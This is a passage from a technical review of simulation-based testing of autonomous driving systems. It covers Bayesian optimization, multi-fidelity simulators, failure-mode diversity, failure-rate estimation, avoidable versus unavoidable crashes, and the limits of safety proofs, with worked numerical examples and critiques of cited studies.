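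Before the search, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair, one fast and one accurate, and recorded whether the two simulators agreed on pass or fail. They then trained a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's parameters. During the search, a scenario runs in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the accurate one otherwise.

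The simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but that result was nearly always a pass. Both found a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. MFBO-Drive's 92.5% could hide the same weakness, since two simulators can agree on most scenarios and still disagree on most failures.

The table gives averages over six searches with equal computing time. The surrogate method skips the simulation when a model trained on earlier runs predicts the result with high confidence. The table counts only failures that also occurred in the accurate simulator.

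| Test | Failures, accurate simulator only | Failures, surrogate method | Failures, SimFusion | Tests per search, accurate simulator only | Tests per search, SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 | 360 | 410 |
| Cut-in | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 | 320 | 305 |
| Motorway lane change | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 70 | 118 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs in that simulator. Extra tests do not explain the whole gain, because in the cut-in test SimFusion found 38% more failures with slightly fewer tests. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the search benefits from following two different sets of scores.

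They credit the classifier with the improvement, but their own check suggests it played a smaller role. SimFusion found only 22% more failures than random switching between simulators for FrenetiX, and 17% more for Autoware Mini. For FrenetiX, this means random switching found about 36 failures per search, so the classifier accounts for roughly 8 of the 28 extra failures.

Training the classifier also requires simulations. For the pedestrian test, collecting the paired runs took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a three-hour search. Spread over six searches, this raised the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single search, it would be about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds with the accurate simulator alone. The time saved therefore depends on how often the tester can reuse the classifier. A software update may change where the simulators agree, and Sorokin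 and colleagues did not test whether an old classifier still works on a new version.

The switching rule also misses some failures. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed when rerun in the accurate one in the pedestrian test, and 16% did in the FrenetiX test.

### Running several tests at once

Running simulations on several machines at once shortens the tester's wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* calls parallel simulation an obvious strategy and cites a pipeline that spreads batches of simulations over many computers. At 320 seconds per query, 75 queries take 6.7 hours one after another, or 80 minutes in 15 rounds of five parallel queries.

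The initial tests lose nothing this way, because their choice does not depend on any results, but the choice of later tests does. In the earlier worked example, a cut-in at 0.2 scored 0, one at 0.6 scored 1, and the upper confidence bound with $\kappa=3$ was highest near 0.90 (a start at 2.7 seconds). A tester with two machines who took the two highest-rated candidates would run cut-ins at about 0.90 and 0.91, which are practically the same test.

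The tester can avoid this because the variance formula uses the tests' positions but not their scores. Treating the cut-in at 0.90 as already run reduces the uncertainty around it and leaves the predicted mean unchanged. The upper bound is then highest near 0.43 (1.3 seconds), so the second machine runs a very different cut-in.

The tester made that sensible choice without knowing the first result. If the cut-in at 0.90 scores 0, a tester who had waited would also have run the one near 0.43 next. But if the cut-in at 0.90 scores 2, much worse than the earlier close call, a tester who had waited would have tried 1.0 to see whether an even later start is worse still. The second machine has already used its run elsewhere. With five tests per round, AdvSim's model would have been updated with new results 11 times instead of 55.

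*Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) uses Bayesian optimization to adjust a generative model instead of choosing each test separately. The model then generates scenarios for a cluster of machines. On one example scenario, this did substantially better than spreading the simulations uniformly.

When there are many scenes to test, the tester can avoid the loss from running simulations in parallel by giving each machine a different scene. A hundred machines can then each run one query at a time, and every choice still uses all the earlier results from its scene. Repeats of a noisy scenario also run well in parallel, because the tester has already decided what to run.

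## Does the search find many kinds of failure or the same one again?

If a search of 75 queries produces 20 crashes, the engineers fixing the driving system need to know whether they have 20 problems or one. A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a cause or a pattern of motion, and there can be far fewer modes than failures. *Dynasto* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with a search over starting conditions, clustered roughly 200 distinct failures into only about 12 patterns for each driving system.

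### Why the search returns to the same crash

A search for the highest score gives little weight to finding a second failure mode. Suppose any score above 1 means a crash, and the worst crash so far scored 3. One candidate for the next test is a slight variation on that crash, with a predicted score of 2.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Another is a milder crash of a different kind, with a predicted score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected improvement is 0.020 for the variation and 0.0002 for the new kind of crash. The upper confidence bound with $\kappa=3$ is also higher for the variation, at 3.25 compared with 3.00.

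*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that methods that look for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most severe. This is a drawback unless the tester only wants the worst case. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a motion planner and found that the search kept sampling the same failures when they removed the part of their method that favours unexplored scenarios.

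### Worst case, coverage and rate

Let $\gamma$ be the score at which a run counts as a failure, and let $p(\delta)$ describe how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. A tester may want to know any of three things:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}J(\delta),\qquad F=\{\delta\in\Delta:\ J(\delta)\ge\gamma\},\qquad P_F=\int_F p(\delta)\,d\delta.$$

These are the worst case, the full set of failures, and the rate at which failures would occur on the road.

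A worst-case search, a map of failures and an estimate of the failure rate can draw attention to different problems. Suppose the failure set $F$ has two separate regions. The larger fills 10% of the permitted set but contains only one in 100,000 real cut-ins. The smaller fills 0.5% of the set but contains one in 1,000. A worst-case search reports whichever region has the highest score, while a map must include both. The failure rate depends almost entirely on the smaller region. Corso and colleagues note that the rate matters for acceptance and certification.

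According to *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, the surrogate only has to rank candidates well to find one failure. To estimate a failure rate, it has to represent every cluster of failures, and its probabilities have to match real frequencies. For example, if it gives each of 100 scenarios a 20% chance of failing, about 20 should fail.

### A planner with two failure modes

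In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi and colleagues mapped their motorway planner's failures before searching for them, so they could see which ones each search missed. The ego vehicle starts 50 to 100 metres behind another vehicle on a straight two-lane road and has to follow it, overtake it or stop. The ego vehicle's speed ranges from 5 to 25 metres per second, and the other vehicle's from 0 to 20.

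The experiment covered every combination of 11 gaps and 11 speeds for each vehicle, 1,331 runs in all. The ego vehicle left the road in 56 runs, and in another 52 the planner could not find any plan at the start. There were no collisions, because the planner treats its safety distance as a constraint it may never break.

They then ran ten searches for each combination of two acquisition functions and the two scores described earlier. The continuous score is the ego vehicle's greatest sideways distance from the centre line of the road, and the discrete score is whether the planner found a plan. *Probability of improvement* picks the candidate most likely to beat the best score so far, however small the improvement. *Thompson sampling* draws a random function from the Gaussian process and tests the point where that function is highest, which makes its choices more varied. Each search began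 with 15 initial tests and ended when it had found both failure modes or reached 150 runs.

| Score | Acquisition function | Searches that missed a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance | Probability of improvement | 5 of 10 |
| Plan found or not | Probability of improvement | 2 of 10 |
| Sideways distance | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |
| Plan found or not | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |

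The continuous score could not detect one of the failure modes. When the planner finds no plan, the ego vehicle never moves, so the score stays at its starting position, 1.75 metres from the centre line. No run can score lower than that, so the Gaussian process treated these failures as the safest scenarios. Once a search using probability of improvement had found a run that left the road, it kept testing similar scenarios. The discrete score, as described earlier, kept the search exploring until it reached a failure. With so few searches, the difference between five misses and two could be chance, but the continuous score's inability to detect this failure mode follows directly from how the score works.

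The median search found each failure mode in fewer than 100 runs, compared with 1,331 for the grid. That is a weak comparison, because finding one example of each mode doesn't require a full grid. Random draws from the same grid would find both modes after about 37 runs on average, with less than a 1% chance of missing one in 150 runs. Searches using probability of improvement did much worse than random draws would, and a median below 100 does not show that Thompson sampling did better. The stopping rule also relied on the grid, because without it a tester would not know there was a second failure mode to wait for.

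A second experiment added wind, road friction and the ego vehicle's sideways starting position, giving a grid of 19,800 runs. The ego vehicle left the road in 6,174 runs, and the planner found no plan in 720. With Thompson sampling and the continuous score, one search took 472 runs to find a case without a plan, while random draws from the grid would take fewer than 30 on average. Awasthi and colleagues then alternated between the two scores with each query, which made the search for this failure mode faster and more consistent. Testers can use this method only for failure modes they already know how to score.

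### Keeping away from known failures

A tester who cannot list the failure modes in advance can penalise candidates that resemble failures already found. A simple version is

$$A_n(\delta)=U_n(\delta)-\lambda\max_{\delta'\in F_n}\rho(\delta,\delta'),$$

where $U_n$ is the upper confidence bound, $F_n$ is the set of failures so far, $\rho$ is the correlation under the kernel, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example with $\kappa=1$, the tester chose a cut-in at 0.7, right beside the close call at 0.6, over one at 1.0. If the close call counts as a failure and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalties are 0.44 and 0.07. The cut-in at 1.0 now wins by 1.06 to 0.92.

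The tester can also exclude the area around each failure and restart the search outside it, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues did with box-shaped regions. Both remedies get weaker as parameters are added. With two parameters scaled from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.5 around a failure in the middle covers 79% of the space. With 24 parameters, it covers about a ten-billionth, so the next search can find the same crash just outside the ball.

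Searching for variety also uses queries that could have found more failures. The method of Parashar and colleagues groups earlier tests into clusters and looks for candidates far from every cluster or between two of them. It keeps the candidates that it predicts will fail, then spreads each batch of tests across them. The table shows the results of removing parts of the method in an experiment on detection failures in recorded driving scenes.

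| Version | Tests that found a failure (%) | Spread of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24 | 0.78 |
| No search for novelty, no spreading of batches | 32 | 0.48 |
| Search for novelty alone | 11 | 0.91 |

The spread is based on the average distance between pairs of failures, which is only a rough guide to variety. Two groups of near-identical crashes can get a high value if the groups are far apart.

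In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) used a language model to propose tests and Gaussian processes to keep track of the results. Each test is a combination of keywords, which the software converts into numbers for the Gaussian processes. In a fixed share of steps, the Gaussian processes choose the test instead of the language model. The paper does not test a driving system, and its closest case is a vision system that spots other aircraft, with 1,440 combinations of season, weather, cloud, background and time of day. In that case, the search found many more failures when the Gaussian processes chose some of the tests. When the language model chose every test, it exploited the patterns it had found and could miss unrelated failures.

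The paper describes the replacement as the most likely failure in one place and as the most uncertain test in another, so it is unclear whether exploration produced the gain. For driving, the result at most suggests that a tester who follows a promising pattern should save some queries for other regions. Keywords could describe a manoeuvre or a type of road, but they would leave out the exact timing that many cut-in crashes depend on.

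### Testing near the boundary

To map failures, a tester can look for the edges of the failure regions. The predicted probability that a candidate fails is

$$P_n(\delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_n(\delta)-\gamma}{s_n(\delta)}\right),$$

and *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* rates each candidate by

$$B_n(\delta)=1-2\left|P_n(\delta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

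The rating is 1 when the model predicts a 50% chance of failure and 0 when it predicts a 0% or 100% chance. A variation on a known crash therefore gets a rating near 0, however severe the crash is. Unlike the classifier that Batsch and colleagues used, this rule can start before the tester has seen any failure, because it is based on continuous scores.

The two cut-ins in the worked example are at 0.2, with a score of 0, and at 0.6, with a score of 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the rating reaches 1 at about 0.39, between the two tests, and again at about 0.84, where the predicted score falls back to 0.5. The rule ranks these candidates equally, although the standard deviation is 0.59 at the first and 0.87 at the second.

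*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adds a multiple of the standard deviation to a similar rule, which would break the tie in favour of 0.84. The method also gives more weight to situations that are common in operation, and gradually reduces that weight so that the search eventually covers the whole boundary. Each round runs one test near the boundary, one where the model is most uncertain, and one from a region where the model predicts failure. Moss and colleagues developed the method for aircraft, and their main case was a runway detector with two parameters.

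The evidence from driving is encouraging but comes from long searches. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* applied its rule for choosing tests to four scenarios with 5 to 20 parameters, using 5,000 to 10,000 runs per search in a simple two-dimensional simulator. With most of the surrogates, a tester could select a group of scenarios that contained 90% of all failures and in which failures were at least 100 times as common as in random scenarios. Finding the last 10% was much harder, and in some cases the model was no better than random selection. The choice of tests generally mattered more than the type of surrogate. With 75 queries, a tester can expect at best a rough outline of the failure boundary.

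### Finding new failures and estimating their rate

In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha and colleagues at Waymo look for failures that are both new and likely in real traffic, and estimate how often failures occur. They want new failures because engineers are usually already working on the known ones, and likely failures because those should be fixed first. Their method, BAMS, chooses which recorded driving segments to simulate, using 12 numbers to describe each segment, and does not change any trajectories.

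A Gaussian process gives each segment $x$ a failure probability $p_n(x)$. The uncertainty about whether it fails is

$$h_n(x)=p_n(x)\big(1-p_n(x)\big),$$

which is highest at even odds, like the boundary rating. For each possible test, BAMS calculates how much the result should reduce the average of $h_n$ over all segments, per unit of computing cost. A test in a common type of situation reduces the uncertainty for many similar segments at once. A test that closely resembles an earlier one reduces it very little. The rule therefore favours situations that are common but not yet tested. The average of $h_n$ is also an upper limit on the variance of the model's estimate of the failure rate.

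The experiment used 44,911 segments, each with 32 simulated runs, and scored them by time to collision. Sinha and colleagues set the failure threshold so that 1% of segments, about 449, counted as failures. BAMS first had a budget equal to 50 full evaluations, 20 of them for random tests. It could also evaluate a segment with 5 of its 32 runs, which counted as 5/32 of a full evaluation. It then drew about 2,246 segments for full evaluation, favouring those with a high predicted failure probability, and corrected for this preference when estimating the failure rate.

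| Method | Failures found (%) | Relative variance of the rate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51.1 | 0.0085 |
| Same model, first tests chosen at random | 46.0 | 0.0143 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6 | 0.0443 |
| Sampling by predicted difficulty | 5.1 | 0.0540 |
| Monte Carlo | 4.8 | 0.1350 |

The relative variance is the variance divided by the square of the true rate. For BAMS, it corresponds to a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points when the true rate is 1%.

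Sinha and colleagues report that BAMS found ten times as many failures as Monte Carlo sampling and had one-fifteenth the variance. The variance comparison overstates BAMS's advantage because their Monte Carlo baseline drew segments according to random weights, which adds variance. If every segment is equally likely to be drawn, 2,246 draws give a relative variance of $0.99/(0.01\times 2246)=0.044$, about five times that of BAMS.

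Most of the improvement in finding failures came from using a model. With randomly chosen tests, using the same model still uncovered 46% of the failures. Choosing the tests with BAMS raised that share by 5 percentage points and reduced the variance by 40%.

BAMS also found fewer failures because it sampled segments to estimate the failure rate. Its weighted random sample contained 51% of all failures, while the 2,246 segments it ranked as most likely to fail contained about 80%. A tester who only wants failures would find more by running the top-ranked segments, but their results alone would not give an unbiased rate.

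None of these figures is a count of failure modes. As evidence of variety, the paper shows five of the segments that BAMS selected, which include busy junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. Five segments from the version with random tests differ mainly in road type. The cross-entropy method, which moves its sampling towards the most dangerous results so far, ended up sampling only some of the failure regions.

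Parashar and colleagues later compared BAMS with their own method on scenes described by 384 numbers, using 170 tests. Their method found more failures and a wider variety of them. They attribute this to the Gaussian process, which performed poorly at that scale, but BAMS was designed for scenes described by 12 numbers and for a few dozen tests.

### A grid of crash types

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) used a grid to force variety. It attacked two planners that drive from camera images, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Rendering one short scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, so Seyam and colleagues built a surrogate that needs no images. It is a copy of the planner's planning module, with a small trained adapter that feeds it the true positions of other vehicles. The surrogate's gradients show how to adjust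 the attacking vehicle's acceleration and steering at every step to bring a collision closer.

They note that a single optimized attack "tends to rediscover the same failure". To address this, they use MAP-Elites, a *quality-diversity* search that looks for the best example of each type instead of the best overall. It sorts attacks into a five-by-five grid by time gap at contact and approach angle, and keeps only the attack in each cell that comes closest to the ego vehicle. A stronger rear-end attack cannot replace a weaker side impact because they are in different cells.

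To build the surrogate, the tester needs the planner's weights and a record of its internal features, so this is not a black-box method. With the surrogate, the search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search on the real planner would take about 4,300, because it would have to render every candidate.

The attacks fell into six types. Those against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those against SparseDrive also included many head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front. The experiment had no comparison without the grid, so it does not show that the grid found more failure modes. Only the closest attack in the grid was kept for each of 50 recorded scenes, so the variety may come largely from the scenes. The six types also describe how the attacker moved, which may not match what went wrong in the planner.

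The surrogate missed nearly half of the collisions that the real planners had on ordinary recordings. In the rendered attack scenes, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. Because the surrogate receives true positions, it cannot reveal detection failures. To see how much this mattered, Seyam and colleagues used a separate closed-loop benchmark and found that both planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions. This check sorts failures by cause, which measuring distances between scenarios cannot do.

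The scenes were still useful for training. After fine-tuning on its own 50 scenes, SparseDrive's collision rate on the benchmark fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes instead, its rate fell only to 30.8%, so the two planners seem to have partly different weaknesses.

A tester with black-box access could combine the same kind of grid with a Gaussian process, since the time gap and approach angle can be calculated from the simulated paths. But with 75 queries, a 25-cell grid would allow only three queries per cell. A six-cell grid, with two time gaps and three angles, would allow about 12.

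## What do the results show about a driving system's safety?

A simulated crash is evidence of a defect only if another road user could plausibly have moved that way and a better driver would have avoided the crash. The crash also has to recur when the system replans continuously instead of following one plan, and when it uses real sensors instead of simulated ones. A search that finds no crash is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the search may not have tried the trajectories that cause crashes.

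### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call a test a *false rejection* if it fails a driving system in a situation its vehicle could not physically handle. They argue that most methods for generating critical tests cause false rejections because these methods ignore how hard the vehicle can brake and accelerate.

For a simple cut-in, the tester can check this with arithmetic before running anything. Suppose the other car enters the lane with a gap $g$ and then holds its speed, while the ego vehicle closes on it at speed $v$. If the ego vehicle responds after $t$ seconds and brakes at $a$, it avoids a collision when

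$$g > v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The Waymo cut-in described earlier had a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 4.4 metres per second. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 3.8 metres to avoid a crash by braking, so it can avoid this one. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, it would need 9.3 metres, so braking could not prevent a crash from the same 5 metre gap. That crash would not be evidence of a fault in the software unless the ego vehicle could have steered around the other car.

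AdvSim keeps the human driver's recorded path free of collisions, so the self-driving system always has a way to avoid crashing. This restriction also excludes many useful tests. The alternative is to allow every crash and determine afterwards which ones were avoidable.

### Rewinding the crash by two seconds

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) sorted crashes by replaying their last moments with a different driver. Their planner uses a standard formula to set speed from the gap to another vehicle, and it receives true positions instead of sensor data. They tested it in two junction scenes, one where an oncoming car turns across the ego vehicle's path and one where a car crosses from the side.

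After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds and tried up to 100 other settings of three planner parameters. If any setting avoided the collision, they classed it as avoidable by that planner. Otherwise, they rewound again and handed the ego vehicle to a separate collision-avoiding agent. If the agent also crashed, they classed the collision as unavoidable. The other cars kept reacting during the replay instead of repeating their recorded motion.

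The other cars followed driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. Nishiyama and colleagues compared two sets of 50 policies, one in which the policies behaved alike and one in which they behaved differently from one another. They ran each policy from 300 starting layouts, so each row of the table covers 15,000 runs.

| Scene | Other drivers | Failures | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only by the other agent | Unavoidable |
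|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

About a quarter of the failures (134 of 511) were unavoidable, but the share ranged from 10% to 48%. In one cluster of unavoidable crashes, a car had left its route and driven straight at the ego vehicle, even though its training had rewarded following the route and avoiding collisions. Policies meant to drive normally can therefore still produce motion that a tester should reject as implausible.

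The avoidable crashes were more informative. In one, the car ahead stopped suddenly while turning a corner. The ego vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit the car, because the planner checked for vehicles only within a narrow angle in front. A wider angle would probably have prevented this crash, but it might make the planner brake for harmless vehicles elsewhere.

"Unavoidable" here means only that two particular methods failed to escape. The replacement agent was not an especially good driver. At each step it sampled 30 random actions, estimated the risk of each by assuming random driving afterwards, and took the one with the lowest estimate.

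Rewinding two seconds from impact was enough in these tests because the ego vehicle never exceeded 2 metres per second and could stop within that time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary queue is 60 metres away two seconds before impact, but needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car had no room to steer, the test would class the crash as unavoidable, so the tester should rewind further on a motorway, where braking even one second earlier would have prevented this crash.

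Changing the planner's settings requires more than black-box access, but the second check does not, because an outside tester who controls the simulator can replace the whole driving system with another driver.

### Crashes that replanning would prevent

An open-loop test can show a collision where a closed-loop test shows none, and vice versa. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 metres per second and a car merges 12 metres ahead at 11 metres per second. In open loop, a plan that holds the ego vehicle's speed ends in a collision after three seconds. In closed loop, the system plans again after half a second, when the gap is still 10 metres. If it then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it matches the other car's speed after the gap has shrunk by another 4 metres, to 6.

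An open-loop test can also miss a failure that takes several decisions to develop. Suppose a steering error moves the ego vehicle 5 centimetres left of its plan every half-second, and the system each time plans straight ahead from the vehicle's new position. A car 2 metres wide that starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane reaches the lane marking after 7.5 seconds. An open-loop test assumes that the ego vehicle follows its one plan exactly, so the drift never appears.

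*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a more general reason for such disagreements. An open-loop test scores the system in situations that a human driver's choices led to, whereas in closed loop the system has to deal with the results of its own choices. Open-loop scores also often penalise a safe plan just because it differs from the human's.

That second problem affects AdvSim's imitation term and its reported distances from the human path. In their comparison of driving benchmarks, Wang and colleagues at Bosch also looked at seven systems that had both a distance from the recorded path and a closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, which is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Seven systems are too few for this result to establish or rule out a useful relationship.

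Their weak correlation of 0.45 between open-loop collisions and the closed-loop score does not show how well open-loop collisions predict closed-loop collisions, because the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best open-loop collision result of the eight systems but came fifth in closed loop, which they attribute to its caution.

*ADV3D* has more direct evidence, although it changed vehicle shapes instead of trajectories. The Waabi researchers searched for harmful shapes once with the ego vehicle fixed to its recorded path and once in closed loop, then tested both sets in closed loop on two lidar-based systems.

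| Shapes | Detection precision, system A (%) | Jerk, system A (m/s³) | Occupancy precision, system B (%) | Jerk, system B (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | 0.331 | 83.1 | 0.315 |
| Found in open loop | 88.3 | 0.337 | 85.7 | 0.424 |
| Found in closed loop | 80.1 | 0.401 | 78.8 | 0.431 |

For system A, the effect of the open-loop shapes almost vanished. For system B, they made the ride nearly as jerky as the closed-loop shapes did, even though perception improved. In a further test on one recording, where the other vehicles also reacted, the open-loop shape still lowered system A's precision from 98.7% to 59.3%. Only some open-loop findings hold in closed loop, so a tester has to rerun each one to find out which do. Wang and colleagues scored their AdvSim scenarios only in open loop, so it is unknown how many of P3's collisions would still happen if it could replan.

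### Crashes caused by the simulator

A failure may also come from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. This excludes failures caused by a fault in only one simulator, such as a badly modelled tyre. It cannot exclude failures caused by an error that all three share, and it may discard a genuine failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. Results can also vary between runs of the same simulator, so the tester should repeat a run before calling a failure invalid.

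No real lidar data exist for the altered scenes in AdvSim's crashes. Staging the manoeuvres on a closed course would provide some, since Li and colleagues note that testers can control the surrounding objects there. This is practical for a few crashes, but not for 4,000 scenarios.

### When the search finds nothing

One confirmed, avoidable crash is enough to show that a defect exists. Any number of clean runs is weaker evidence of safety. If failures fill 1% of the permitted space, 75 independent random tests miss all of them with probability

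$$(1-0.01)^{75}=0.47.$$

The chance of a clean result is then slightly less than even. After 75 clean random runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that failures fill less than 3.9% of the space. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and 0.1% takes 2,995, or 11 days at 320 seconds each. These percentages are shares of the space the tester chose, and don't measure how often such situations occur on the road.

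Ghosh and colleagues ran into this when they tested a controller for a simulated robot arm. They repeated a random search of 200 runs ten times, and three of the ten searches found no violation, although violations existed. If violations filled about 0.6% of the space, one would expect about three in ten such searches to find none.

A guided search can do much better, but only if scores rise towards the failure. Suppose the search begins with 20 random tests, as many as AdvSim used. If the failure region fills 1% of the space, there is an 82% chance that all 20 tests miss it. If near misses surround the region and together with it fill 20% of the space, the chance that no initial test lands in this larger area is about 1%. The model can then usually use the differences in scores to choose tests closer to the failure.

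Without such a slope, nothing guides the remaining 55 queries to the failure. If the model directs them all to another promising area, the chance of missing the failure stays at 82%, higher than with 75 random tests. The crash between the Cruise car and the bus may have been an isolated failure of this kind, since simulations of very similar situations hardly ever reproduced it. A guided search that finds no failures also doesn't support the 3.9% limit, because its queries are not independent random draws.

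A driving system that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. Li and colleagues call a system *rational* if passing a hard test implies passing the easier ones, and found that most of the eight openly available driving systems they tested lacked this property or a related consistency property. One reason is that a system chooses between different responses. It might brake correctly for a very close cut-in but try to change lanes for a milder one and hit a third car. Testers therefore cannot test only the most severe cut-ins and assume the system will handle the rest.

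Easy tests can also mislead, because an unsafe system can pass them. Li and colleagues call this *false acceptance*. If a traffic light is green and the ego vehicle can drive through without changing speed, a reckless system passes the test as easily as a careful one. Likewise, a vehicle cutting in 60 metres ahead hardly tests the planner but still adds a pass to the total.

### Proving that no failure exists

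When a search finds no violations, a Gaussian process can, under strong assumptions, be used to prove that there are none in the space searched. Ghosh and colleagues write each safety requirement as a smooth function that is positive when the system meets it. They combine the functions by taking the minimum when all the requirements must hold and the maximum when one is enough, as in the rule about fuel and speed described earlier. The result is the safety margin, and the search looks for its lowest value because a negative margin means a violation.

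Each function $m_i$ gets its own Gaussian process, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, and a lower confidence bound

$$l_i(\delta)=\mu_i(\delta)-\kappa_n s_i(\delta).$$

Because a minimum or maximum only selects one of its inputs, applying the same combination to the lower bounds gives a lower bound on the overall margin. The next test goes where that bound is lowest. If even the lowest value is above zero, the bounds exclude a violation everywhere, and the system is safe throughout the permitted space with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof requires

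$$\kappa_n=\sum_i B_i+4\sigma\sqrt{1+\ln(1/\alpha)+\sum_i I_i}.$$

Here $\sigma$ limits the noise, which must not produce extreme values too often, and $I_i$ is the information the tests have given about function $i$. The crucial quantity is $B_i$, an upper limit on the function's *norm*, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel.

Suppose a single margin depends only on a cut-in's start time, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The length scale is 0.2, the prior variance is 1 and there is no noise, so $\kappa_n$ equals $B$. Six evenly spaced tests keep the standard deviation below 0.18 everywhere. If the lowest predicted margin is 1 and $B$ is 3, the lower bound is at least 0.47, and the tester has proved that every start time is safe. If $B$ is 10 instead, the bound could be as low as −0.75, so the tester can't prove this from the same six tests.

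The scores can show that a proposed $B$ is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the function may be rougher between the tests. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable value of $B$ from what they know about a system. They studied methods that use the same kind of bound to tune a machine's controller while avoiding unsafe settings, and found that an invalid $B$ led to significant safety violations. They also point out that most implementations replace the calculated multiplier with a constant, usually 2, and so lose the guarantee.

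With a full driving system, the safety margin can jump when a tiny change in a cut-in makes the planner switch from braking to changing lanes. A function that jumps has no finite norm with the usual kernels, so no value of $B$ is valid. Separate Gaussian processes handle the corners that a minimum or maximum creates, but not these jumps.

The large number of parameters is the other obstacle. With 24 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, 75 tests barely reduce the uncertainty at a typical candidate, as calculated earlier, so the lower bound at that candidate stays far below zero however well the system drove in every test. Testing every point on a grid with six values per parameter would take about $5\times10^{18}$ tests.

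Researchers have tried to relax the assumption about the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates a limit on the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues instead assume a known limit on how fast the score can change. If the safety margin changes by at most 10 metres for each second that a cut-in is shifted, a test with a 2-metre margin shows that all starting times within 0.2 seconds of the tested one are also safe. Engineers can judge this assumption more easily, but a planner that switches abruptly violates it too.

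Ghosh and colleagues used their experiments to find violations, not to certify a controller. The largest experiment had 100 parameters, one for each sensor reading of an obstacle's position as a car approached it. With 250 runs, Bayesian optimization found more violations than random sampling, and the worst violation it found was about twice as severe. The controller was a simple linear rule, so there is little reason to expect the same result with a planner that chooses between manoeuvres.

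### What a collision rate under attack leaves out

AdvSim's collision rates depend on the search as well as the driving system. With P3 unchanged, its collision rate on the same 409 scenes ranged from 9.0% to 33.5%, depending on the objective, the search method and the number of vehicles changed.

The query budget also affects the reported collision rate. Suppose 0.5% of the permitted trajectories in every scene cause a crash, and the tester draws them at random. The tester would report a collision in 31% of scenes with 75 queries per scene, and in 78% with 300. Wider bounds on the trajectories could also change the rate.

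Such a rate is therefore not the probability of crashing on the road. Estimating that probability requires weighting each situation by how often it occurs, as BAMS does for recorded driving. Comparing two systems' rates can also mislead, even with the same settings, because the search may find one system's failures more easily than the other's. IL collided slightly more often in scenes made for P3 than in scenes made for IL, so its reported rate is lower than the same tester could have found. Running several search methods on each system and keeping the worst result for each scene would reduce this problem.

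### What testers at one carmaker use

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker to assess recent research on testing end-to-end driving systems, which are trained as a whole from sensor data to driving output. Eight of the 16 papers on testing approaches mainly used search or constraints to generate critical scenarios, but none of those eight relied on Bayesian optimization, judging by the review's descriptions.

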